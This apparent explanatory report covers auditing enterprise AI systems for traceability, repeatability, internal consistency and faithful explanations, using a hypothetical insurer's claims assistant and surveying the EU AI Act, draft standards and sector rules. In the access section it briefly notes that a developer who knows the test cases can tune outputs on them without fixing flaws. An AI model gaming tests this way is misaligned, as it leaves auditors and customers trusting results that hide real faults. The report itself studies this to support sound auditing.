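# Verifying the internal consistency and traceability of enterprise AI systems

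## What auditors of an enterprise AI system are asked to check

Companies use enterprise AI systems for work such as scoring loan applications, settling insurance claims, sorting medical images or answering customers. Such a system consists of an AI model, the instructions the company gives it, the documents it retrieves, the tools it can call, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the people who review the results. Auditors examine these systems for people who must rely on them but cannot inspect them, such as a board, a regulator or a business customer. Most of the auditors' vocabulary comes from accountancy and product certification, which sometimes use different words for the same thing.

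### An insurer's claims assistant

A hypothetical insurer handles 10,000 household claims a month. An AI assistant reads each claim and recommends "pay", "refuse" or "refer". A human reviewer decides every claim that the assistant refers and can overturn its other recommendations. The insurer rents the assistant's language model from a vendor instead of training its own. It uses the model through an API, which lets its software send text to the vendor's computers and get text back. Most organisations likewise buy AI rather than build it, as the British trade association techUK observed in a June 2026 statement, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

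When a claim comes in, the insurer's software searches a document store for the policy clauses that seem relevant. It combines these clauses with the claim and a standing set of instructions, called the system prompt, and sends everything to the vendor. The model returns a recommendation with a short statement of reasons.

| Part of the system | What it does with a claim | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
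| Model weights (the numbers that training produced) | Turn the bundle of text into a recommendation | Vendor |
| Vendor's routing and safety filters | Pick the model version that answers; may block text | Vendor |
| Sampling settings | Fix how much chance enters the answer | Insurer, as far as the API allows |
| System prompt | States the task and the rules | Insurer |
| Document store and search | Supply the policy clauses | Insurer |
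| Output filter | Catches malformed answers | Insurer |
| Human reviewer | Decides referred claims, overturns others | Insurer |

Any of these parts can change while the model stays the same. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this configuration drift. Their examples include a new tool, a looser filter threshold, and a routing rule that applies to some users or at some times of day. An audit of a test set-up therefore supports conclusions about the live one only if someone has shown that the two match. The insurer can freeze its own prompt and document store, but it cannot freeze the vendor's routing and may not learn that it has changed.

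The same paper covers companies that develop the most capable models, not those that only use them. It does conclude, however, that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. That seems right for claims about how the model behaves, but it is too strong for claims about the insurer's own records, since a log of what the insurer sent and received can be complete even if no one has audited the vendor.

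### Assurance, audit, testing and certification

Assurance is a reasoned conclusion, given to someone who must rely on a system, that the system meets stated criteria. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022) contains the text of ISAE 3000, the standard accountants use to give assurance on matters other than historical accounts. A practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion that should raise the confidence of readers other than the party responsible for what is being examined. Either the company measures its own system and the practitioner checks the result, or the practitioner measures the system directly.

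Both arrangements need criteria, the benchmarks for the judgement. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) states, "Without standards we have advice, not assurance". An insurer that wants assurance that its assistant is stable must therefore first write down how stable it should be, for instance that at least 99 claims in 100 get the same recommendation when resubmitted.

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the vocabulary of the certification trade, gives testing, audit and certification narrower meanings. Testing determines a characteristic of an object by a set procedure, such as submitting 500 old claims twice and counting the answers that change. An audit gathers relevant information, including test results, and judges how far the object meets requirements fixed beforehand. Certification is an independent party's formal statement that the object meets those requirements.

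UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. An insurer could earn that certificate for how it manages its AI work, but the certificate would not be evidence that its system gives two identical claims the same answer.

Audits also differ by who performs them. First-party auditors are the insurer's own audit team or an outside consultant the insurer hires and directs. Second-party auditors have a user's interest in the system, such as a bank that sells the insurer's policies, or the insurer itself when it audits the vendor. Third-party auditors are independent of the supplier and have no user's interest in the system. Regulators are hard to place in this scheme. The 2020 vocabulary classifies consumer-protection regulators as second parties, while a note in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*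 (2025), a draft standard on logging for AI systems, classifies government agencies as third parties.

A practitioner can give reasonable assurance or the weaker limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts more risk, runs fewer or different tests or draws smaller samples, and words the conclusion negatively. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), gives model wordings for both. In a limited assurance report, the practitioner writes that "nothing came to our attention to indicate" a material misstatement, and in a reasonable assurance report, that "in our opinion" management's assertion "is reasonably stated". No practitioner can give absolute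 assurance, because the risk never falls to zero.

A larger sample lets an auditor rule out lower rates of inconsistency. If an auditor resubmits 60 randomly chosen claims and every answer comes back unchanged, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of claims, or 500 a month, would get a different answer on resubmission. With 300 unchanged claims, that limit falls to about 1%, or 100 a month.

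ICAEW cautions that auditors can do light work on a listed company's half-year accounts because double-entry bookkeeping, earlier audits and familiar trends support the figures, whereas a carbon footprint that one employee worked out on a spreadsheet may have none of that support. The claims assistant is closer to the spreadsheet, because it has no equivalent of double-entry bookkeeping to check each recommendation against.

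Certification vocabulary also distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An auditor can verify that the assistant gave the recorded answers to July's 10,000 claims, but can confirm only that it is plausible the assistant will treat August's claims the same way.

Definitions of "audit" and "assurance" vary. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) treats an audit as a retrospective and rather punitive check on outcomes, and assurance as a constructive review of process and outcomes throughout a system's life. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, defines assurance as a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk. Its review of about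 50 frameworks and reports repeatedly found conflicting or missing definitions. A buyer therefore learns very little from the claim that a product "has AI assurance" unless the seller specifies which definition applies.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities. The software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

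The setting that most directly governs the draw is the temperature, T:

probability of a token = exp(its score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

Suppose a model scores the possible answers to a borderline claim as 2 for "pay", 1 for "refer" and 0 for "refuse", and no other token scores high enough to matter. At a temperature (T) of 1, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and two submissions of the claim get the same answer only 51% of the time. At T = 0.5, the probability of "pay" rises to 87% and agreement rises to 77%. As T approaches zero, the model picks the top-scoring token nearly every time, although the output of real services can still vary at that setting because of their hardware and serving software.

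At a low temperature, the assistant answers "pay" every time for the borderline claim, just as it does for a claim where "pay" leads by a wide margin. An auditor who sees only the text cannot tell the two claims apart, but one who sees the logits could. Random sampling also has more opportunities to change the recommendation when the assistant writes out its reasons first, because one different word near the start can lead to a different conclusion.

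### Four questions about one refusal

In March the assistant recommends refusing a £4,200 claim for water damage, the reviewer lets the refusal stand, and the customer complains. The auditor now has four things to find out, and evidence about one may be no help with another.

Auditors check whether the insurer can reconstruct the decision. This requires traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was built, changed and operated (laws and standards add their own definitions). Here, the insurer needs records of the claim as submitted, the prompt in force that day, the retrieved clauses, the model version, the sampling settings, the output, and what the reviewer did. ISO/IEC's draft logging standard uses a related term, auditability, for the capability of collecting the evidence an audit needs and making it available. If an insurer has perfect logs but its vendor contract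 forbids showing them to outsiders, the system is traceable but not very auditable.

Auditors are asked to check repeatability, which means that a system gives the same output when the same input is submitted again under the same conditions. If the vendor replaced the model in April, a different answer to the same input in May is not a failure of repeatability, because the system has changed. The customer may not care about this distinction, so auditors also need the broader idea of behavioural stability, which means keeping behaviour within stated limits across repeated runs, harmless changes of input (such as a typing error) and time.

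Auditors are asked to check internal consistency, which is agreement among a model's answers to related questions, and between those answers, its stated reasons and its internal activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes an input). For example, suppose two neighbours hold the same insurance policy and the same burst pipe floods both kitchens. If the assistant pays one claim and refuses the other on every run, its answers are repeatable but inconsistent with each other. Any customer could notice some inconsistencies, while others can be measured only by someone with access to the model's internals.

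Auditors check the faithfulness of an explanation, which is the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the output. For example, an assistant refuses a claim and writes that the customer reported the damage too late. The auditor changes the reporting date to one within the deadline, and the assistant still refuses. The auditor then changes only the postcode, and the answer changes to "pay", which shows that the explanation has little faithfulness.

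A system can do well on all four criteria and still be wrong. For example, the document store might hold last year's policy wording, which excluded leaks from washing machines, although this year's wording covers them. The assistant would then refuse every such claim, on every run and for every customer, even though those customers are owed money. It would accurately cite the old exclusion as its reason, and the log would record all of it. Correctness therefore needs a separate criterion, which here is the policy in force.

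A system can also keep good records and still behave inconsistently. A broker submits the £4,200 claim twice by mistake, and the assistant recommends "pay" the first time and "refuse" the second. The insurer has logged everything, and the logs show the same bundle of text, the same model version and a temperature of 1 both times, but different random draws. The auditor can retrace both decisions token by token and confirm that the recommendations differed because of random sampling.

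The answers may also differ between the model and the whole system. If the model treats a duplicate claim differently from the original and a reviewer notices, the insurer's decision can still be consistent. Reviewers who disagree about referred claims can also make the insurer's decisions inconsistent, even when the model is consistent. Brundage and colleagues use the term abstraction error for a conclusion that treats one component as if it were the whole. An auditor of a claims system may be tempted to test only the model, because it is easy to query, and present the results as findings about the whole system.

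### What the auditor can get access to

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audit techniques by the access each one needs. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs, which is enough to run test sets and search by hand for inputs that cause failures. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal activations. The auditor needs this access to study the mechanisms inside the model or to retrain it slightly to bring out dormant behaviour. Grey-box access is between the two and can include, for example, the probabilities from which the model's words are drawn. Access to documentation, source code and training data is a separate category, called "outside-the-box" access.

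Publications define levels of audit access differently. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically excludes it. An audit contract should therefore list the items the auditor can access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also makes the best case for black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. Such access exposes little of the developer's intellectual property, works on any kind of model, and makes it easy to repeat queries, which is awkward when auditing human decision-makers. The paper calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor queries the same configuration that customers use, and configuration drift is a reason to doubt that they are the same.

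Casper and colleagues raise two further difficulties. An auditor with only black-box access cannot tell whether the model or a filter blocked an answer. A developer who knows the test cases can also adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

The insurer's auditor can use black-box queries to largely check repeatability and whether related claims fit together. Queries also give partial evidence about reasons, as in the postcode trial. They cannot test the part of internal consistency that concerns activations, and the auditor needs records rather than queries to reconstruct a past decision.

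Most third-party evaluations still relied on black-box access in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. The lowest level, which they called limited and considered the peak of current practice, relies on API access over weeks or a few months, with some extras such as logits. The second takes at least months and adds partial access to internals; they equated it with reasonable assurance in accounting. The third includes full white-box access, and they judged it not yet feasible.

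Auditors can find it hard to get even the lesser kinds of access. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that assurance firms told the government that lack of information about the systems they examine is a barrier. Companies may withhold material because they want to protect commercial secrets, put delivery first, do not see the risks, or fear that sharing too much will weaken their security. The government asked a consortium to map what information each type of assurance service needs. That work was still going on in mid-2026, chaired by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, and techUK's *One year on* describes BCS's role. Our insurer could give an auditor access to its prompts, document store and logs right away, but it has never held the model's weights, so an auditor who wants those must get them from the vendor.

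## What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed binding rules on records and stability for enterprise AI systems, but they cover only high-risk systems and do not apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices and machinery. Lawmakers postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

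Most of the other texts an auditor might cite are voluntary, unfinished or advisory. A published standard binds a company only if the company has agreed to follow it, for instance in a contract. A draft is not binding, and its wording can change before publication. Supervisory guidance describes what a regulator's examiners expect to find. A firm that departs from it will need to explain why, but has not necessarily broken a law.

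The EU AI Act states the results a provider must achieve and leaves the methods to European standards bodies. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. Providers may comply in some other way, but then they must show that their approach meets those requirements.

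The insurer's claims assistant would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, because Annex III's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not settling household claims. The Act also applies to a British company only if it supplies the system in the EU or the system's output is used there. If the insurer adapted its assistant to price health policies for customers in Ireland, the new system would be high-risk. The insurer would be the provider, because it assembled the system and put it into service under its own name, and also the deployer, because it uses the system.

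### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

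For most systems, Article 12 does not list what a log must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Logs for these systems must at least show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system checked, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the results. The insurer's pricing assistant has no such minimum. Article 12 does not mention the system prompt, retrieved documents or sampling settings, although a provider would struggle to spot an unplanned change without some record of which version was running.

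Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report problems to the provider.

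Six months is short for this kind of dispute. If the insurer deletes its logs as soon as the minimum period ends, the record of a quotation given in March will be gone when the customer complains in October. The technical documentation will still exist, because Article 18 requires providers to keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. The auditor could then study how the insurer designed the system, but would have no record of what the system did with this customer.

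The words "under their control" also matter because the insurer and the vendor control different records. The insurer has the record of what it sent to the vendor and what came back, while the vendor has the record of which model version produced the response and whether a filter intervened. Because the vendor supplies a component, it does not have the high-risk provider's logging duties. Article 25 instead requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. An auditor should therefore read the vendor agreement before the logs, since it determines whether the vendor's records are obtainable.

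Under the Act, regulators can demand a provider's logs if they give reasons, but an auditor hired by a business customer has no matching right. The Act does not usually require an outside auditor, because the providers of most Annex III systems assess their own conformity. Whether a system can be audited therefore depends largely on what the parties have negotiated.

### How much reconstruction counts as traceability

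Article 12 requires "a level of traceability" suited to the system's purpose but does not define traceability. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC propose a definition in prEN 18229-1, a draft standard on logging that forms Part 1 of their *AI trustworthiness framework*. The draft went out for public comment in May 2026. Its catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, about six months before the first obligations begin.

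The draft first defines traceability broadly, as the ability to trace an AI system and its history from specification to retirement. A note then narrows the meaning for Article 12 to the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from the system's automatically generated logs. The account is sufficient if a competent authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

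That requires much less than reconstructing a decision. The broker who submitted one claim twice received "pay" the first time and "refuse" the second. A log supports both of the checks in the note if it shows that the same version handled both submissions and that both were household claims of the kind the system was built for, even if it omits the random draws that explain the difference. The note mentions only authorities and providers as verifiers, so it does not guarantee that a deployer, a customer or an independent auditor could reach the same conclusion from the logs.

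Even the version check is difficult for a company that rents its model. The insurer can record the version of its own prompt and software. For the model, it can record the version label that the vendor returns with each answer, but that label is the vendor's own statement about what ran. If the vendor changes a routing rule without changing the label, the insurer's log will wrongly show that the system matches the version on the market.

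The draft ties the amount of traceability to risk. Providers must choose a level that suits the system's purpose, then compare the hazardous situations they have identified with a table of characteristics, each of which brings extra requirements. The first is irreversible harm. If a hazardous situation could cause it, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For a system that reads scans, this could mean keeping logs for years rather than the six-month minimum, because a missed tumour may not come to light for that long.

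The required level of logging depends on what counts as harm. The draft includes injury, damage to health and interference with fundamental rights, which can be economic. Damage to property counts only where it can lead to one of these, so a wrongly refused kitchen repair might not raise the level of logging. An auditor should examine the hazard analysis early because the provider carries it out. If the provider overlooked a hazard, it probably also failed to log the events that would reveal the hazard.

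CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to speed up standards for the AI Act. Drafts that receive a positive response at the public comment stage can skip the final vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If the logging draft takes this route, its first edition could keep wording that commenters have criticised.

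### What goes into a log

The European draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of its technical detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international text specifies the logging, while the European one connects it to the Act and makes the presumption of conformity possible. Smith reported in June 2026 that the international text had just reached the final-draft stage, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it as a final draft. A German adoption project already refers to ISO/IEC 24970:2026, but its European version still carries the prefix for a final draft. The details below come from the draft that national bodies began voting on in November 2025, so auditors should check the published wording before relying on them.

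In that draft, ISO/IEC group the triggers for logging into three kinds. Some arise in operation: software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. Others come from automated monitoring, which may detect unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, or model drift. The rest come from human oversight, such as when a reviewer intervenes.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes the information that log entries must capture. Most of it concerns errors: codes, messages, severity, the operation that failed, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. For context, entries must also include timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

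These fields are useful when a system crashes, but the troublesome quotation in March did not involve a crash. The assistant received a well-formed request and returned a well-formed price, so the error fields are empty, and the auditor depends on whatever the insurer chose to record about ordinary requests. Under the draft, logs "can" include inputs, outputs and decisions, and events "should" have timestamps. In standards writing, "can" marks a possibility, "should" a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, so the draft does not require any of these, even timestamps.

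The firm requirements leave room for judgement. The provider must log inputs and outputs relevant to detecting an event, as often as is technically feasible and necessary to manage the risk. Separate log entries must be linkable where this is feasible, relevant to the system's purpose and necessary to manage risk. Two insurers with the same assistant could therefore both conform if one stores every prompt in full and the other stores a sample.

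This flexibility exists because logging costs money, can slow a system down and may collect unneeded personal data. The draft's introduction also acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running. In return, the technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria for choosing events, along with any limits that storage or privacy impose. An auditor can challenge that justification even when the log records few events.

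The draft's list of triggers has a more serious gap for consistency, because it does not include a check that compares related cases. Suppose the assistant pays one neighbour's claim for a burst pipe and refuses the other's. The requests need not be unusual, and neither produces an error. A drift monitor might not detect the contradiction either, because the assistant may have treated the two households differently from its first day. The contradiction is visible only when the two log entries are compared, so it will trigger a new entry only if the insurer has built a check that compares them.

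### Management systems and voluntary schemes

One European standard written for the Act is finished. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) announced that EN 18286 was approved in June. It covers the provider's quality management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures the provider uses to meet its legal duties. The July 2026 data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality portal, lists EN 18286 as published and the standards on risk management and logging as still in development. CEN and CENELEC expected the Commission to publish the reference to EN 18286 in the Official Journal later in 2026. The presumption of conformity begins only with that publication.

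The October 2025 draft of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) uses "quality" to mean fulfilment of regulatory requirements. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general quality standard, which also covers customer expectations. A company could therefore run an excellent quality system in the draft's sense and still have customers who find its chatbot erratic. The draft's clauses on system changes, monitoring after sale, serious incidents and the handling of failures to meet requirements do matter for stability, but they govern how the provider manages its work.

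The same draft defines verification as confirming, through objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled. The evidence can come from testing or from reviewing documents. Here too, someone must set a figure for stability before an auditor can verify it.

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in 2023, covers organisations that buy AI as well as those that build it. Its control on event logs requires organisations to decide at which stages of a system's life to keep logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. According to Aviso Consultancy, these logs can help show that a system is operating as intended and detect performance outside its intended conditions, and they can include the date and time of each use. Slovenia's standards body, SIST, published the European adoption in May 2026 (*Information technology*, 2026). Adoption as a European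 standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. It uses an engineering definition of reliability, which is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Organisations that follow the framework demonstrate before deployment that a system is valid and reliable, document how far the results generalise, and monitor the system in production. They choose the tests and thresholds themselves.

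Australia's Digital Transformation Agency includes "end-to-end auditability" as a criterion in its 2025 technical standard for the government's use of AI, meaning that people can trace and inspect decisions and processes across a system's life. This covers more than the European note on Article 12 because it includes choices about data and design as well as the system's operation. The standard is for government agencies, so private companies will mostly encounter it as suppliers.

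Two other schemes come from industry. The Cloud Security Alliance published its AI Controls Matrix in 2025. The matrix lists 243 control objectives, each describing a safeguard that an organisation should have, and one of its 18 domains covers logging and monitoring. An auditor can check whether each safeguard exists and works. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, requires logging and regular third-party testing, including tests for invented answers. Of the voluntary schemes here, AIUC-1 comes closest to examining behaviour directly, but its tests for invented answers check only correctness, so an agent could pass them while treating equivalent customers differently.

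Some audit duties fall on the companies that develop the underlying models. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. These audits could give the insurer a report about its vendor, but the law puts no duty on the insurer.

### What "perform consistently" means

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the closest thing to a binding requirement for stability. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies within them or in their environment. Providers must declare accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use.

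Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act does not define "consistent" performance or specify how to measure it. The Act also leaves "lifecycle" undefined. The term could mean the same as "lifetime" in Article 12, or it could also include the design stage. They suggest measuring consistency as machine learning researchers do, by the variance of a metric such as accuracy over time. Performance could count as consistent if the variance is low, meaning that the metric stays close to its average. How low it must be would depend on the use, and some variation is unavoidable.

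If a system's accuracy over four months is 98%, 92%, 98% and 92%, the average is 95% and each month is 3 points from it, so the variance is 9 and the standard deviation is 3 points. A system that scores 95% every month has a variance of zero, but so does one that scores 60% every month, so the Act's separate requirement of an appropriate level of accuracy is also necessary.

Variance in accuracy can miss changes that customers would notice. Suppose the insurer keeps a test set of 1,000 old health applications, each with a price band that its underwriters have agreed is correct. The assistant gets 950 right in both March and April. If April's 50 errors fall on different applications from March's, then 100 applications, or one in ten, have received a different price band, yet the assistant counts as perfectly consistent when consistency is measured by variance in accuracy. Nolte and colleagues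 mention in passing that some researchers treat consistency as a metric in its own right. That would work better here because it would count the changed answers directly.

A related difficulty arises with robustness, which researchers often measure as the gap between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on altered ones, such as applications with typing errors. Nolte and colleagues warn that a system may look more robust under one accuracy metric than another. For example, the assistant might process 1,000 applications, of which 20 need referral to a doctor. It handles all of them correctly on clean inputs, but when typing errors are added, it misses 10 of the 20 referrals and makes no other mistakes. Overall accuracy drops from 100% to 99%, while the share of necessary referrals that it catches drops from 100% to 50%. A provider that declares only overall accuracy would give a correct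 figure but leave out that typing errors cause the assistant to miss half of the necessary referrals.

Article 15 applies to systems, while most technical research on robustness tests models. Nolte and colleagues argue that a provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results into a judgement about the whole. Separate assessment would help an auditor find the source of a fault. It is a less convincing way to judge the whole system, because components that each pass can still fail together, as when the model correctly applies an outdated clause. Nolte and colleagues recognise that components depend on each other and recommend formally describing how to evaluate the whole system. An auditor of the pricing assistant would still want tests that run from the application form to the final price.

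The Act also doesn't specify how much robustness is enough. It requires an "appropriate" level but also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which sounds stricter. Nolte and colleagues resolve this tension by reading the second phrase as specifying what the first means. Providers must also consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act accepts that some risk will remain. Nolte and colleagues conclude that technical standards and Commission guidelines should explain how to measure consistent performance and how to decide what level a system needs.

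The obvious place for that explanation was prEN 18229-2, the second part of the trustworthiness framework. In May 2025, the *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from DIN, Germany's standards body, described Part 2 as covering accuracy and robustness, but that is no longer its subject. A later DIN entry keeps the old title but has an abstract about transparency, and lists a draft for January 2027. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry also has "Transparency" in the title. DIN now lists separate projects for accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5), both with a start date of 4 August 2026.

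Part 2 therefore does not clarify the meaning of "perform consistently", and an auditor who cites it for stability is probably using an old list. Neither of the new entries includes a draft. Part 2 will have taken at least 16 months to go from registration to a listed draft. At that pace, a draft on robustness would appear in December 2027, when the first obligations start. The committee may go faster if it can reuse earlier text.

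Even finished standards may not set numerical limits. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. If the robustness standard does the same, the insurer will decide how much variation in its prices is acceptable, and its auditor will check the assistant against that limit. The auditor can still ask how the insurer chose the limit and whether applicants would consider it reasonable.

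### Exact repetition in drug factories, and an exemption in banks

Rules for particular industries can be much more specific. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 to its guide on good manufacturing practice for medicines. The draft permits only static, deterministic models for critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Such models do not learn while in use and always give the same output for the same input.

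The draft rule makes repeatability a condition of use. It excludes generative AI, including large language models, from critical uses. A manufacturer may use generative AI elsewhere if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is fit for its purpose. Regulators are now reconsidering the exclusion.

The strict rule, that a model must always give the same output for the same input, makes investigations far easier. When a model that inspects vials rejects one, the manufacturer can rerun the image and get the same rejection. But a deterministic model can still accept a vial photographed in the morning and reject the same vial photographed in the afternoon, because a change in lighting makes the two images different inputs, and it will repeat both answers whenever those images are rerun. The rule also excludes systems whose answers vary in harmless ways, such as an assistant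 that words the same correct summary differently each time. For such systems, a limit on how often the substance of the answer changes would be a better criterion than identical output.

The US Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 (2026) is supervisory guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or harms customers by relying on a faulty or misused model. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an assistant built on a language model, even if both influence the same loan.

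Leaving a technology out of scope neither permits nor forbids it. The bank's general duties to manage risk and treat customers lawfully still apply, but its auditor has no specific supervisory text for judging the assistant. Supervisors promised a request for information on the subject, which would collect views from banks and others but would not itself create any requirement.

If the draft took effect unchanged, an auditor who found a language model making critical decisions in a drug factory could report a clear breach. In a bank, however, the auditor would first have to agree with the bank on criteria, perhaps by adapting what the guidance requires of conventional models.

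### Whether any text requires proof of internal consistency

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Records | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 15, 19 and 26 | Binding law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | "Perform consistently"; accuracy declared |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft | Enough to check version and intended purpose | None set |
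| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft in June 2026 | Risk-based events, with detail on errors | Drift can trigger an entry |
| EN 18286 | Published voluntary standard | Documents on management and changes | Monitoring after sale |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published voluntary standard | Event logs at least while in use | Monitoring |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Documented tests and limits | Reliability shown, then monitored |
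| Australian technical standard | For government agencies | Decisions and processes across the system's life | Testing and monitoring |
| Cloud Security Alliance matrix | Voluntary | Logging and monitoring controls | No general threshold |
| AIUC-1 | Voluntary | Logs of agents' activity | Regular third-party tests |
| Draft GMP Annex 22 | Draft guidance | Test records and change control | Identical outputs for identical inputs in critical uses |
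| SR 26-2 | Supervisory guidance | None for generative AI | None for generative AI |

None of these texts requires a company to prove that a model is internally consistent, though a few provisions come close. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists requests for standards in ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Internal consistency is not one of them.

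Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "inconsistencies that may occur within the system". A lawyer could argue that this covers incompatible answers to equivalent cases, such as those given to the neighbours with the burst pipe. But the provider may meet the duty through organisational measures. A reviewer who catches the conflicting answers makes the system more resilient without making the model more consistent. The provider would have to show that it took suitable measures, which is much easier than showing that no contradictions exist.

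When an outside body assesses a high-risk system, Annex VII of the Act allows it to obtain the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable means of checking conformity have proved insufficient. Article 74 lets market surveillance authorities see source code under strict conditions. These powers could provide white-box access that a private auditor would struggle to negotiate. However, they exist to check conformity with the Act's requirements, which do not include agreement between a model's activations and its answers.

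For most Annex III systems, Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. An applicant for Irish health cover, for example, could ask why the price was so high. The response must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but the Article does not set a test of the explanation's faithfulness.

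For critical uses in drug manufacture, draft Annex 22 would require the manufacturer to record which features of the input contributed to a result during testing, using attribution methods or heat maps where applicable, and to review whether the model relied on appropriate features. For example, a reviewer could use a heat map to discover that a model correctly rejected a vial, but did so because of a reflection on the glass. This evidence about how the model works comes from selected test cases, and the method used to produce it may be inaccurate.

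There is no stronger rule for a practical reason: a requirement of internal consistency would need a definition, a measurement and a threshold. Standards bodies have not yet published even a draft that supplies these for the simpler idea of consistent performance. If legislators required internal consistency now, auditors might be unable to certify it honestly.

A company can still adopt a narrower criterion of its own. The insurer could require, for example, that no more than five of 1,000 pairs of applications receive different prices when the two applications in each pair differ only in a detail that should not affect the price. It could put that limit in its quality objectives and in its contract with the auditor, who could check whether the system meets it by running the pairs through the live system.

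## What can be proved about a model's consistency

An insurer that runs 1,000 matched pairs of applications through its system learns how the system treated those pairs. Mathematical methods can extend the conclusion to untested cases. Formal verification can prove that a neural network gives the same answer to every input in a defined set, and statistics can put an upper bound on a system's failure rate for cases like those in a random sample. Both methods depend on conditions that are hard to meet with a rented language model, and a dishonest company can break some of them on purpose.

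### Proving that every nearby input gets the same answer

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is a standard for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. In its draft text, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), the analyst describes the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement as a formula, and applies a formal method, which ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. According to the draft, statistics can demonstrate that a system keeps performing under varying conditions, but proving it requires formal analysis.

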